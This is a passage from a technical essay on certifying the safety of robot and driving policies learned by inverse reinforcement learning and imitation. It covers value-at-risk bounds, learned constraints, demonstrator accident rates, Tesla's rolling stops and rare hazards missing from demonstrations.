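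A higher discount factor reduces the problem. At 0.99, a crash 50 steps ahead keeps 61% of its weight. Knox and colleagues leave discounting out of their calculations entirely. They point out that the undiscounted sum is generally considered the correct objective for tasks with a definite end, such as a trip, and that researchers discount mainly to help their learning algorithms. An engineer can therefore train a policy with discounting and evaluate it without discounting.

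### Three simulated drivers

Brown and Niekum tested whether their bound could at least distinguish safe drivers from dangerous ones. In their simulator, a car travels down a three-lane highway faster than the traffic around it. At each step it can stay in its lane or move one lane left or right, including off the road on either side. The reward is a weighted sum of six features, one for each of the five lanes (counting the two off-road strips) and one for being in a collision. The discount factor is 0.9.

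The learner received a single demonstration of 100 steps. The demonstrator changed lanes at random but never hit a car or left the road. Brown and Niekum then computed bounds for three policies that they had built for the purpose. They compared the value-at-risk bound, with both levels at 95%, with the feature-count bound, the largest difference in any one feature total. The results are averages over 20 repetitions:

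| Policy | Collisions | Value-at-risk bound | Feature-count bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids cars, prefers the right lane | 0 | 0.85 | 5.51 |
| Stays on the road, ignores other cars | 13.65 | 1.09 | 1.93 |
| Stays on the road, tries to hit cars | 42.75 | 2.44 | 4.11 |

The value-at-risk bound ranked the policies correctly, but the feature-count bound ranked the only collision-free policy last. That policy spends most of its time in the right lane, whereas the demonstrator used all three, and the feature-count bound allows for a reward function that depends only on lane use. A car is in some lane at every step but in a collision only occasionally, so differences in lane use are much larger than differences in collisions.

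The value-at-risk bound does better because it uses the demonstrator's individual choices. A driver who changes lanes at random probably has no strong preference among the lanes, so reward functions that strongly penalise the right lane lose weight in the posterior. The same driver repeatedly passed up lane changes that would have hit a car, so reward functions that don't penalise collisions fit the demonstrations poorly and lose weight too. The reward functions that keep most of the weight heavily penalise aiming at other cars, but not keeping right.

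This result is useful for screening because the method identified the worst policy by a wide margin with one short recording and no stated reward function.

The policy with no collisions has a bound of 0.85, and the bound for the policy with 13.65 collisions is only 0.24 higher. Much of the 0.85 probably reflects uncertainty about the demonstrator's lane preferences, which is unrelated to safety. A policy that used the lanes as the demonstrator did but had one or two collisions might well receive a lower bound than the policy with none.

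A gap of 0.85 also doesn't rule out much. The absolute weights sum to 1, so the most favourable case for the conversion is a reward function that puts all its weight on collisions. Nothing else in the reward can then offset a collision, and a gap of 0.85 allows 0.85 more discounted collisions than the best policy has. Spread evenly over time, that is one extra collision every 12 steps, and any smaller weight on collisions allows more.

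An analyst who can calculate a policy's return under each sampled reward function can get a collision figure more directly, by calculating the return under a reward of 1 for every collision and 0 for everything else. The result is the policy's expected number of collisions, and it doesn't depend on the demonstrator's weights. Like the bound, it is only as good as the simulator. An assessor who receives a bound should ask for this number as well, preferably without discounting.

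Minimising the bound can still make a policy more cautious. In another small test, Brown and Niekum gave the learner one demonstration, which suggested that red cells were worse than white ones but didn't show how much worse. The policy based on the single most likely reward function treated red as only slightly worse. When they adjusted the policy step by step to reduce its 99% value-at-risk bound, the policy avoided the red cells, which might have been much worse. This hedging is valuable when the features include the hazard and the demonstrations leave its weight uncertain.

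### Limits on costs instead of return

Many researchers would reply that offsetting is the result of putting safety into the return in the first place. They would keep the reward for progress and comfort, and give each kind of harm its own limit. A Markov decision process with such limits is called a constrained Markov decision process. Each constraint has a cost function, such as 1 for every step spent too close to another car, and a policy is safe if its expected discounted cost stays below a threshold:

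$$J_j(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t c_j(s_t,a_t)\;\middle|\;\pi\right]\le\xi_j\quad\text{for every constraint }j.$$

*Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2023) proves that inverse reinforcement learning alone can't guarantee safety in this sense. Suppose, for example, that overtaking saves time, but a constraint allows it on at most 30% of trips. The fastest driver who respects the limit overtakes on exactly 30% of trips. A reward function without constraints can make that behaviour optimal only if overtaking and waiting earn the same reward, because otherwise the driver would do better by always choosing one of them. But then overtaking on every trip is also optimal, so a policy that does this has a performance gap of zero even though it overtakes more than three times as often as the limit allows.

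They also show that a single penalty may not be able to replace a constraint across different tasks, even when the tasks' rewards are known. A penalty that deters a driver with time to spare may not deter one in a hurry, whereas a constraint applies equally to both.

Their own method does not infer a reward function. It starts from several demonstrators who may want different things but all respect the same unknown constraints. Costs are weighted sums of known features, so each demonstrator can be represented by a vector of feature totals, $\mu(\pi_i)$, as in Abbeel and Ng's method. The safe set consists of every policy whose totals are a weighted average of the demonstrators':

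$$\mathcal{S}=\left\{\pi\;:\;\mu(\pi)=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\lambda_i\,\mu(\pi_i),\;\;\lambda_i\ge0,\;\;\sum_{i=1}^{k}\lambda_i=1\right\}.$$

Suppose one driver has totals of 4 for speeding and 0 for following too closely, and another has 0 and 2. A policy with totals of 2 and 1 is halfway between them. If both drivers are within every limit on a weighted sum of these totals, the policy is too, so it is safe even though nobody knows the limits. The method can't certify a policy with totals of 4 and 2, because there might be a limit on the two combined. It also can't certify a policy with totals of 0 and 0, because it doesn't assume that less of a feature is safer.

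Lindner and colleagues prove that every policy in the set satisfies the true constraints, even if the demonstrators are not optimal. They also prove that the set can't be any larger without further assumptions, because for any policy outside it, there are rewards and constraints under which all the demonstrators are optimal and that policy is unsafe.

This rules out the offsetting example. If collisions are among the features and no demonstrator ever has one, every weighted average of the demonstrators' feature totals has a collision total of zero. The learned policy with one collision is therefore outside the set, however much progress it makes. Because a collision count can't be negative, an expected total of zero means that collisions have probability zero.

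But nobody observes the true totals. If 10,000 recorded trips contain no collision, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 3,300, at 95% confidence. Lindner and colleagues' guarantee for totals estimated from recordings allows a policy to exceed a limit by up to $\epsilon$. With three features, three constraints, ten demonstrators, a discount factor of 0.9 and 95% confidence, their formula requires about 9,600 runs from each demonstrator to keep the excess below 0.1. The number grows in proportion to $1/\epsilon^2$, so keeping the excess below one in 100,000 would require nearly a trillion runs from each.

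The constraints also hold only in expectation and with discounting. A policy can meet a limit of 0.01 discounted collisions by crashing immediately on one trip in a hundred, or by crashing on every trip at step 44 or later.

In simulation, the method performed as the theory predicts. Lindner and colleagues first tested it in grid worlds where constraints limited how often the agent could visit certain cells. The method consistently returned safe policies, including when they changed the goals or the dynamics after learning. None of the versions of inverse reinforcement learning they tried learned safe policies. An idealised imitator, which reused the best demonstrated policy, was safe until the dynamics changed.

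The next tests used a simulated four-way intersection. In one, the demonstrations contained only left and right turns, and the car had to drive straight on. In another, the other drivers were defensive during the demonstrations and aggressive afterwards. The method stayed safe in both and needed about 200 demonstrations to reach high returns. Policies learned by inverse reinforcement learning usually avoided crashes but broke the speed limit and drove too close to other vehicles when that earned more reward. The method's safety record is partly due to a fallback that kept the car standing still before the intersection when the optimiser could not find a policy inside the safe set. Whenever the optimiser did find one, that policy met the true constraints.

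### Limits at every step

Some recent methods keep the limit on average cost but drop the explicit safe set. In *Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning*, Papadopoulos and Vouros (2025) maximise reward while keeping the learned policy close to the demonstrator's, so that it should enter costly states about as often as the demonstrator does. They describe the constraints as softly satisfied and acknowledge that small departures from the demonstrator may incur high costs. This concern is serious for crashes, because a one-second departure can be enough to cause one.

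Their later method, in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026), treats states that no demonstration visited as possibly unsafe. It tries to keep the value of acting in such states below that of comparable demonstrated behaviour, so that a high reward doesn't lead the policy into them. They prove that this inequality holds, though only in expectation, when every state is judged either safe or unsafe, but it isn't guaranteed when the judgement is a probability.

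A hard constraint is closer to what people usually mean by a safety rule. It must hold at every step with probability 1, so good average performance can't make up for a violation, and discounting has no effect on it. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, infer such constraints from safe demonstrations alone. They learn a local model of the dynamics from the recordings, then use it to generate small variations on each demonstration that would have earned more reward. If a driver who wants to arrive quickly passes up a faster line through a bend, a constraint probably rules it out. The method therefore treats these variations as examples of unsafe behaviour, and nobody has to collect real ones.

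In simulation, the method recovered constraints more accurately than earlier methods that learn from fixed data, and the resulting policies were safer. The method assumes that the demonstrations are locally optimal and, in its main version, that the reward is known. If the driver did not notice the faster line, the method may learn a constraint that doesn't exist. Zhang and colleagues also note that inverse constrained reinforcement learning, an earlier family of methods, has few theoretical guarantees that the recovered constraint is accurate. "Probability 1" describes the constraint that the demonstrator is supposed to obey, not the probability that the learned version is correct.

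The opposite error, forbidding too much, is also common. Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, observe that learned constraints typically forbid everything the expert did not do. They reduce the problem by using demonstrations of many tasks. For example, a kitchen robot that has seen people both make sandwiches and clear tables is less likely to treat either activity as forbidden. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) builds on this approach to learn control barrier functions, a tool from control theory.

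A control barrier function $h$ gives every state a score, positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. It also limits how quickly the score may fall from one step to the next, and the limit tightens as the score approaches zero. For example, a car can drive fast towards a distant wall but has to slow down as it gets closer. If the function and the model of the dynamics are both correct, there is always an action that keeps the system in the safe region.

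Vishwakarma, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Discriminative Barrier Functions for Safe Adversarial Imitation Learning from Observation*, restrict the inferred reward to functions of this form. During training they label the expert's states as safe and the learner's as unsafe, which is crude because some of the learner's states are safe. The method nevertheless reduced collisions in simulated navigation, and they tested it on a real robot with obstacle arrangements absent from training. This is evidence that the learned function generalises, but the mathematical guarantee applies only to a correct barrier function, and these tests don't establish that the learned one is correct.

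All of these methods assume that the demonstrations are safe. If every demonstrator follows the car ahead too closely, the learned limit will permit that distance.

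## Deciding whether the demonstrator is a safe reference

A certified limit on extra accidents is a limit on a difference. To get from there to the learned policy's own accident rate, an assessor has to add the demonstrator's rate:

$$A^L\;\le\;A^D+\Delta.$$

Here $A^L$ and $A^D$ are the accident rates of the learned policy and the demonstrator, in a unit such as injuries per lift. $\Delta$ is the certified excess, the performance gap converted into extra accidents in the same unit. If nobody has measured $A^D$, the guarantee sets no absolute limit on $A^L$. For example, a robot certified to cause at most one more injury per 10,000 lifts than the nurses could injure two patients in 10,000 lifts or two hundred, depending on the nurses' own injury rate.

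### Measuring the demonstrator

Suppose a hospital logs four injuries in 20,000 lifts by nurses. The observed rate is 2 per 10,000, but at 95% confidence the true rate could be as high as 4.6. If a robot is certified to cause at most 1 more injury per 10,000 lifts than the nurses, the hospital can claim a limit of 5.6 for the robot, not the 3 it would get from the observed rate. If the certified limit on the excess also holds with 95% probability, then it and the nurses' limit both hold with at least 90% probability. If the hospital logs only half of all injuries, the nurses' limit doubles to 9.2.

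The demonstrations are too few to establish the demonstrator's injury rate. Fifty recorded lifts without an injury are compatible with a true rate of 5.8%, or 580 per 10,000. The hospital needs a separate accident record, with the number of lifts it covers, a definition of injury, and different counts for bruises and broken hips.

The safety record used to judge the demonstrator has to be that of the people who were recorded. Suppose experienced nurses injure 1 patient per 10,000 lifts, agency staff injure 6, and the experienced nurses do 80% of the lifts. The hospital's overall rate is 2 per 10,000. But if agency staff had more time for the project and supplied 80% of the recordings, the rate weighted by each group's share of the recordings is 5 per 10,000. The documentation should therefore state who demonstrated, how much each person contributed, and how the developers chose them.

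It should also state which recordings the developers discarded. If they deleted every lift that went wrong, the nurses look more reliable in the data than they are, and an analyst who estimates the reliability parameter $\beta$ from the remaining recordings will set it too high. The recording conditions matter too. A nurse who knows that a camera is running may check every strap, while the accident log covers the same nurse's unrecorded work at four in the morning. The robot might then be safer than the log suggests, but nobody has measured the accident rate of the behaviour it learned.

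### Random slips

A nurse who occasionally misses a strap when fastening the sling has made a slip, while one who never fastens the lower strap has a habit. Because the softmax likelihood models every error as a slip, the two affect the inferred reward very differently.

To test the effect of slips, Brown and Niekum made their simulated demonstrator take a random action 20% of the time and an optimal one otherwise. They computed the bound for several values of $\beta$, in 200 repetitions. For values above 1 and up to 10, the bound was highly accurate and still tighter than the feature-count bound. It often fell below the true gap at 50, which is within the range of 25 to 500 that earlier researchers had used for expert demonstrators.

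The high setting fails because it makes mistakes far too improbable. If a mistake loses 0.2 in value, the model's probability for it is about 22,000 times lower than for the best action at $\beta=50$, but only 2.7 times lower at $\beta=5$. With four actions, one of them best, this demonstrator makes about 15 mistakes in 100 steps. At the high setting, those mistakes make the true reward function look almost impossible, so the sampler moves towards reward functions under which they were good choices.

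The bound also became tighter as $\beta$ rose, so the least reliable setting gave the tightest bound. An assessor should ask for the bound at several values of $\beta$ and use the largest bound from any value the developer cannot rule out. Values of $\beta$ are also not directly comparable across papers, because Brown and Niekum scale the weights so that their absolute values sum to 1, whereas Trinh and colleagues make their squares sum to 1. For four equal weights, the second convention doubles every reward, so a $\beta$ of 10 under the first corresponds to 5 under the second.

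In a small experiment, Trinh and colleagues also varied the share of suboptimal demonstrations. Their stopping rule stayed more than 95% accurate until about 30% of the demonstrations were suboptimal. False positives, where the robot stops asking for demonstrations although its true gap is still above the threshold, stayed below 5% until about 20% were suboptimal. The false-positive rate matters most for safety, and nearly 5% would already be high for a robot that lifts patients.

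The eleven people in the user study gave suboptimal demonstrations 14% of the time in the grid world and 8% in the driving task. Both averages are below 20%, which is encouraging, but individual participants could still be well above 20%. In the driving task, the participants had written the reward weights themselves, so 8% of their choices were inconsistent with their own stated preferences.

The share of demonstrations the robot needed showed no clear trend as the demonstrations became noisier. When Trinh and colleagues gave it demonstrations that were correct but redundant or uninformative, it asked for more. The number of requests therefore rises when a teacher leaves things unclear, but a reviewer can't use it to detect a careless teacher.

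### A driver who rolls through stop signs

Consider a driver who slows down at every stop sign but never halts. Take two reward functions with equal prior weight. Under one, stopping is worth 1 more than rolling through; under the other, rolling through is worth 1 more. With $\beta=5$, the first gives a roll-through a probability of 0.7% and the second a probability of 99.3%. Each roll-through therefore favours "rolling is preferred" by about 148 to 1, and three of them favour it by about 3.3 million to 1. In general,

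$$\frac{P(\text{rolling preferred}\mid D)}{P(\text{stopping preferred}\mid D)}=e^{\beta\,(n_{\text{roll}}-n_{\text{stop}})},$$

where $n_{\text{roll}}$ and $n_{\text{stop}}$ count the roll-throughs and full stops in the recordings. A lower $\beta$ only delays the result:

| $\beta$ | Odds after 1 roll-through | After 3 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 to 1 | 1.3 to 1 | 2.7 to 1 |
| 1 | 2.7 to 1 | 20 to 1 | 22,000 to 1 |
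| 5 | 148 to 1 | 3.3 million to 1 | $5\times10^{21}$ to 1 |

At $\beta=5$, three roll-throughs are enough to overturn an analyst's prior odds of a million to one that drivers want to stop.

More recordings help when the demonstrator's mistakes are random slips, because the correct choices eventually outnumber them. With this driver, however, they make the error more certain while making the bound look better. Once nearly all the sampled reward functions favour rolling, a policy that rolls through is optimal under nearly all of them, so its calculated gap at stop signs approaches zero. Under the reward function that favours stopping, a vehicle that starts at a stop sign and rolls through it still loses at least 1.

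The driver may roll through the stop sign because he underestimates the danger, in which case the method has inferred the wrong reward. He may also understand the danger and prefer to save time. The method has then inferred his reward correctly, but his preferences are a poor standard for a safety claim. The assessor can't tell from the recordings which explanation is true, but can reject the result either way.

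The accident inequality can still hold when the demonstrator habitually rolls through stop signs. If $A^D$ comes from his actual accident record, it already includes any collisions the habit has caused. But $\Delta$ may be too small. He may glance at the kerb for pedestrians before each roll-through, and if neither the features nor the traffic model includes that glance, the vehicle can learn to roll through without checking. If the glance prevents nine out of ten collisions, the vehicle would roll through stop signs as often as he does but have ten times his collision rate there.

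### Tesla's rolling stops

The closest documented case comes from Tesla. In August 2023 its chief executive, Elon Musk, livestreamed a drive with version 12 of the company's Full Self-Driving software. According to Kothari (2023), in *Key Takeaways From Tesla CEO Elon Musk's FSD V12 Test Drive*, Musk said that the system imitated human drivers after training on video from Tesla cars, and that it had no line of code for stopping at stop signs. At one intersection the car slowed down but drove over the painted stop marker without halting. Ashok Elluswamy, who led the software team, said Tesla's analysis of its data showed that only 0.5% of people actually stop at stop signs. Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk, as quoted by Greenspun (2023), likewise describes a network that "learns from millions of examples of what humans have done".

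This is good evidence that a system trained by imitation behaved as most of its demonstrators do, and the head of the team pointed to human behaviour when it happened. But it doesn't prove that the demonstrations were the cause. It was one event on a livestream, and on the same drive the car nearly ran a red light before Musk intervened, which Kothari describes as apparent confusion. Establishing the cause would require retraining the system without the roll-through demonstrations and checking whether the behaviour disappeared.

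An earlier Tesla rolling stop was a deliberate software function. Tesla told owners in its *Important Safety Recall* letter that the function let cars travel through all-way-stop intersections at up to 5.6 mph, which might increase the risk of a collision. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2022) covered 53,822 vehicles. The company thus declared the rolling stop a safety defect in a car, although nearly all drivers do the same, on Elluswamy's figure. Matching the demonstrator would not have been a sufficient defence, and driving regulation may use a stricter reference anyway, such as a competent and careful driver. The trade site Teslarati reported, also from Isaacson, that US officials were studying whether self-driving cars should be allowed to imitate habits such as creeping at stop signs.

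Not every violation that looks human was learned from human drivers. Sinkewicz (2026), in *Tesla Full Self-Driving repeatedly exceeded speed limits*, reports that a Belgian road-safety group found the system speeding in most of the 30 km/h zones it tested around Brussels. The system may have copied this habit from human drivers, or it may have misread the speed limits. Woodard (2026), in *Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' One Step Closer To Recreating Human Driving*, reports that it also misidentified road signs.

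### Screening the demonstrators

Screening for better demonstrators is worth doing, and Musk made a version of this argument on the livestream when he said that large amounts of mediocre data do not improve driving. But accident records are a weak way to screen. Suppose careful drivers crash once every 500,000 miles on average and careless ones twice as often. After 120,000 miles, 79% of the careful drivers and 62% of the careless ones would still have a clean record.

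Screening for the behaviour itself works better. *RedLight-VLA* (2026), which covers driving models that combine vision, language and action, proposes measures of rule compliance that developers can compute from ordinary driving logs, including how often a car overshoots the stop line at a red light and how far its speed at the line is from the correct speed. Developers could apply similar measures to the human drivers before training, which would make it easy to find a driver who rolls through every stop sign.

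Removing those drivers is harder if nearly everyone has the habit. If drivers stop fully at only 0.5% of crossings, filtering a million recorded crossings would leave 5,000. Those would probably not be typical, because people are more likely to stop when another car is coming, so a system trained on them might learn to stop for traffic but still roll through an empty junction. The underlying difficulty, according to *RedLight-VLA*, is that a recorded path does not by itself show which traffic light or stop line made it correct. The paper proposes training the model separately to recognise the state of the light and the position of the line.

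Screening also changes the demonstrator. If a hospital keeps only the recordings of its three most careful nurses, the injury rate of the whole staff no longer describes the demonstrators. The staff rate may well overstate theirs, but someone has to show that. Developers can screen only for habits they already recognise as unsafe, which is a problem in medicine, where clinicians may share a practice without knowing it is hazardous.

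### Ranking the demonstrations

Instead of discarding recordings, developers can ask people to rank them by quality and infer the reward from the rankings. A common model applies the softmax to pairs, so the more one recording's return exceeds the other's, the more likely a person is to prefer it. Suppose that a full stop and a roll-through again differ in return by 1, and that $\beta=5$. Each time someone ranks the stop higher, the odds shift by 148 to 1 towards "stopping is preferred", which exactly cancels the evidence from one roll-through.

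Cancelling roll-throughs one at a time helps little when there are thousands of them. The method is more promising if the learner uses only the rankings, because the driver's behaviour then no longer counts as evidence of what is desirable. The comparisons still need to include some recordings of full stops.

The main problem is who ranks the recordings. Neither recording is likely to show a crash, and the roll-through is quicker and smoother, so a panel of ordinary drivers might prefer it. If they do, the system will learn the habit from their rankings with the same exponential certainty. If trained examiners rank the recordings, the result may be much better, but the inferred reward will then reflect the examiners' preferences rather than the driver's. The assessor should ask how the developers chose the examiners and how well their rankings predict accidents.

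*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* uses a more detailed kind of label, a declared level of suboptimality. This level could account for a habit if whoever declares it knows about the habit and can estimate how much it reduces the reward.

### Estimating reliability in advance

Brown and Niekum left the choice of $\beta$ for a particular demonstrator to future work, though they noted that other researchers had estimated it from many demonstrations of varying quality. Trinh and colleagues suggest adding a calibration stage before the demonstrations begin, to estimate how suboptimal the demonstrator is and set $\beta$ accordingly, but they haven't tested this.

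Here is how such a stage could work. The analyst gives the demonstrator tasks with a known reward and counts the errors. If every choice has two options whose values differ by 1, an error rate of $e$ corresponds to

$$\beta=\ln\frac{1-e}{e}.$$

An error rate of 14% gives $\beta=1.8$, and 8% gives 2.4. Both are far below 50, so calibration would probably have prevented the failure in Brown and Niekum's noisy test.

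A single error rate can be badly misleading when the errors are habits. Suppose a driver makes 1,000 choices, 20 of them at stop signs. He rolls through all 20 signs and gets every other choice right. His error rate is 2%, well below the level at which Trinh and colleagues saw problems, and it gives $\beta=3.9$. With that value, his 20 roll-throughs favour "rolling is preferred" by more than $10^{33}$ to 1. His correct choices elsewhere raise $\beta$, which strengthens the wrong inference about stop signs.

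Estimating $\beta$ separately for different situations would help. This driver's error rate at stop signs is 100%, and no $\beta$ of zero or more can represent someone who reliably picks the worse option. The best available setting there is $\beta=0$, which makes his behaviour at stop signs uninformative. The uncertainty about stopping then stays in the posterior and can raise the bound. But the calibration has to include stop signs, and the analyst has to know already that stopping is correct. Also, a driver who knows that the test rewards full stops will probably make them, then go back to rolling when the real recordings begin.

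### Outperforming the demonstrator

Defenders of inverse reinforcement learning can also reply that the learner infers what the demonstrator is trying to do and then does it better. This reply is strong when the demonstrator's errors are slips. A nurse who forgets to fasten a strap on one lift in 50 still shows on the other 49 that she wants it fastened, and a robot that infers this can fasten it every time.

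When the demonstrator's error is a habit, the same process can make it worse. If a driver stops at 10% of stop signs and rolls through 90%, the inferred reward favours rolling, and the best policy under that reward rolls through all of them. It scores higher than the driver under the inferred reward because it never stops.

Trinh and colleagues' guarantee of percentage improvement over a baseline has the same weakness, since it depends only on returns under the inferred reward functions. In simulation, the corresponding stopping rule had F1 scores of at least 0.95 for improvements of 20% to 60%, but the simulated demonstrators acted optimally. The formula also gives improvements the wrong sign when the reward counts only harm, because it divides the improvement by the baseline's negative return. If the baseline's return is −10 and the robot's is −5, the robot has halved the harm, but the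 formula gives −50%.

Developers can keep a policy from copying a demonstrator's bad habit by adding a reward of their own. *Imitation Is Not Enough* (2022) combined imitation with reinforcement learning on simple rewards, using more than 100,000 miles of urban driving data. In the most challenging scenarios, the combined method had over 38% fewer failures than a policy trained by imitation alone, though this figure doesn't compare it with the human drivers. If the engineer declares speed at the stop line a bad feature, Syed and Schapire's algorithm can also reduce that speed however the driver behaves.

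Such a policy may be safer than the demonstrator, but a small performance gap is not evidence that it is. Certifying a lower accident rate would require showing that $\Delta$ is negative, which takes data on the policy's own accidents. For example, showing with 95% confidence that a robot's injury rate is at most half the nurses' observed rate of 2 per 10,000 lifts would take about 30,000 lifts without an injury.

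## Checking for catastrophic situations missing from the demonstrations

A developer calculates the excess $\Delta$ from recorded demonstrations, a model of the task and an average over many runs. Any of these can miss a rare catastrophe. Suppose that in one of every 10,000 lifts, the patient's chest drain, a tube that carries fluid out of the chest, has snagged on the bed rail, and lifting the patient would tear it out. The recordings may not include a snagged drain. The model may not include drains, or may have no starting position in which one is snagged. Even if both include it, the harm may be too rare to noticeably change the expected return.

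### How many demonstrations it takes

If lifts are independent and a situation arises with probability $p$ in each, the probability that none of $N$ recorded lifts includes it is $(1-p)^N$. For the snagged drain, this probability is about 90% with 1,000 recorded lifts, and a 95% chance of recording it at least once takes about 30,000. Nine demonstrations were enough to make Brown and Niekum's bound fairly tight, but nine lifts would miss the snagged drain 99.9% of the time. The lifts also have to come from wards where patients have chest drains, because recordings from other wards will not include a snagged one, however many there are.

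There are usually many rare situations, and together they can be common. Suppose there are 500 of them, each arising once in 10,000 lifts and never two at a time, so that 5% of lifts involve one. After 1,000 recordings, about 90% of them are still missing, and the probability that a future lift involves one of these, called the missing mass, is about 4.5%, or one in 22. A standard estimate of the missing mass, due to I. J. Good and Alan Turing, is the number of situations that appear exactly once in the recordings, divided by the number of recordings. Here about 45 situations would appear once, which gives 4.5%. The estimate depends on how the developers label situations. If they use one label for every patient with a drain, a snagged drain won't count as new.

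Missing mass is also central to the theory of imitation. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, analyse a learner that copies the demonstrator's action in every state it has seen and acts arbitrarily elsewhere. If the demonstrator always takes the same action in the same state, this learner can go wrong only in states missing from the recordings. At each step of a run, the expected missing mass is

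$$\sum_{s}p_s(1-p_s)^N\;\le\;\frac{|S|}{eN},$$

where $p_s$ is the probability that the demonstrator is in state $s$ at that step and $|S|$ is the number of states. The inequality holds because no single term can exceed $1/(eN)$. (Rajaraman and colleagues give the limit as $|S|/N$ up to a constant.) A lifting robot that tracks six quantities, each with ten levels, has a million states, so after 1,000 lifts the limit is in the hundreds and rules out nothing. The real missing mass may be far smaller, because most of those states may never occur, so the count of situations seen once is more useful to an assessor.

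Neither figure takes harm into account. A missing mass of 0.1% might consist of unusual pillow arrangements, or it might include every fatal accident.

### An unseen hazard in the posterior

Bayesian inference can't fill this gap, because the softmax likelihood depends only on how the nurse's action compares with her alternatives. If no recorded patient has a drain, none of her actions can tear one out, so the weight $w_d$ that a reward function gives to torn drains has no effect on these values or on the likelihood. If the other weights stay fixed, then

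$$P(w_d\mid w_{\text{other}},D)=P(w_d\mid w_{\text{other}}).$$

After a thousand lifts, the posterior on this point is still exactly the prior. The same is true if the patients have drains but every available action carries the same risk, because adding the same amount to every action's value doesn't change the softmax.

Brown and Niekum's uniform prior gives positive and negative reward weights equal probability. If the nurses record only lifts of patients without drains, half of the posterior probability therefore stays on reward functions that reward tearing out a drain, however many lifts they record.

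Their scaling, under which the absolute weights sum to 1, can also make $w_d$ seem small when the demonstrations contain no drains. Compare a reward function that ignores drains with one that gives them 90% of the weight and divides the remaining 10% among the other features in the same proportions. Differences in value that don't involve drains are ten times smaller under the second. If a good choice beats a bad one by 0.2 under the first, it does so by only 0.02 under the second. With two options and $\beta=10$, the probability of a good choice is 88% under the first and 55% under the second, so ten good choices in a row favour the first by about 111 to 1. An assessor can check for this effect by asking the developer to plot the prior and posterior for each hazard feature. If no recorded choice depended on the hazard, any difference between the two plots comes from the scaling.

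Demonstrators can, however, reveal a danger without causing the harm. Suppose that when a patient has a drain, the nurses always spend twenty seconds moving it clear of the rail before lifting. This extra step is worth 0.2 less than lifting at once if torn drains don't matter, and 0.2 more if they do. With $\beta=10$, seeing the step once favours "drains matter" by 7.4 to 1, and seeing it five times favours it by about 22,000 to 1. The absence of torn drains alone could equally be due to care or luck.

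For this to work, the recordings have to include patients with drains, the nurses have to know about the danger, and the model has to include both the danger and the time the detour takes. The detour is also very weak evidence of how bad the harm is. If moving the drain is worth 1 more than lifting at once, the softmax gives moving it a probability of 99.995%. If it is worth 100 more, the probability is practically 100%, so even five hundred detours would hardly help distinguish a painful accident from a fatal one.

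### Hazards outside the model, and hazards averaged away

Brown and Niekum point out that their bound covers every starting state in the assumed distribution, even if the demonstrations began in only a few of them. A snagged drain can therefore raise the bound without appearing in any recording, as long as the analyst has included it among the starting states. If the analyst has given it probability zero, it adds nothing to the calculated gap between the learned policy and the best policy, whatever the reward function. Similarly, if the transition function does not include straps tearing during a lift, the calculated gap does not account for it. Recording more lifts, drawing more samples or raising $\alpha$ from 0.95 to 0.99 would correct neither omission.

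An assessor therefore needs a list of hazards compiled without looking at the demonstrations, for example from incident reports and equipment faults. For each hazard, the developer should be able to name the states that represent it, give their probability in the model, and show what the learned policy does in them.

A bound on average performance can permit a rare catastrophe even when the hazard is included with the right probability. Suppose a drain snags in one of every 10,000 lifts, and the learned policy tears out every snagged drain, lowering the return by 10 each time. This adds $10/10{,}000=0.001$ to the performance gap, a fiftieth of what a bound of 0.05 allows. A hospital that does 20,000 lifts a year would have about two torn drains a year. If the harm comes late in the lift, discounting shrinks its contribution to the gap further.

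The developer can fix this by calculating the gap separately for lifts that begin with a snagged drain, where it is 10 and easy to see. Brown and colleagues' method does this automatically because it gives a separate bound for each starting state. To measure the gap when a strap tears halfway through a lift, the developer has to start extra simulated runs at the moment it tears.

### Small errors that lead to undemonstrated states

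A learned policy can also create situations that the demonstrators never met. Skilled nurses keep the sling level, so their recordings don't show how to recover from a tilt. If a small error by the robot tilts the sling, the robot has little training data for that state, so its next error will probably be larger.

The standard analysis of this problem goes back to a 2010 result by Ross and Bagnell, which Rajaraman and colleagues restate. Suppose a run has $H$ steps, each worth at most 1, and the learner picks a different action from the demonstrator's with probability $\epsilon$ per step in the demonstrator's usual states. In the worst case, it never recovers from its first mistake. The expected loss is then

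$$\sum_{t=1}^{H}\epsilon(1-\epsilon)^{t-1}(H-t+1)\;\le\;\min\{H,\;\epsilon H^2\}.$$

With 100 steps and one mistake per thousand steps, about 9.5% of runs contain a mistake. The expected loss is 4.9 steps if a mistake loses that step and every later one, compared with 0.1 steps if it loses only the step on which it happens.

Combining this with the limit on missing mass, Rajaraman and colleagues find that a learner that copies the demonstrator falls short of the demonstrator's return by at most about $|S|H^2/N$. A task twice as long therefore needs four times as many demonstrations for the same guarantee. They also prove that no algorithm can do better in the worst case, even one that can ask the demonstrator what to do in every state it reaches during $N$ runs of its own. In a state that nobody has visited, the learner knows neither what the demonstrator would do nor where its own actions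 would lead. If the learner knows the dynamics, it can work out how to get back on course, and the factor $H^2$ drops to at most $H^{3/2}$, which makes the bound ten times smaller for a 100-step task.

Value-at-risk bounds belong to this more favourable case because the analyst calculates the learned policy's return in a model, and the calculation includes any compounding of errors. But the model must also be accurate for tilted slings, where it is least reliable if the developers fitted it to the nurses' recordings.

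Ross and Bagnell's argument counts how often the learner picks a different action from the demonstrator, which works when the list of possible actions is short. A motor speed can take any value, so the learner is nearly always slightly off. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) shows that the error in use can then exceed the error on the demonstrator's data by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the task. If an error grows by 10% per step, a hundredth of a millimetre becomes about 14 centimetres after 100 steps.

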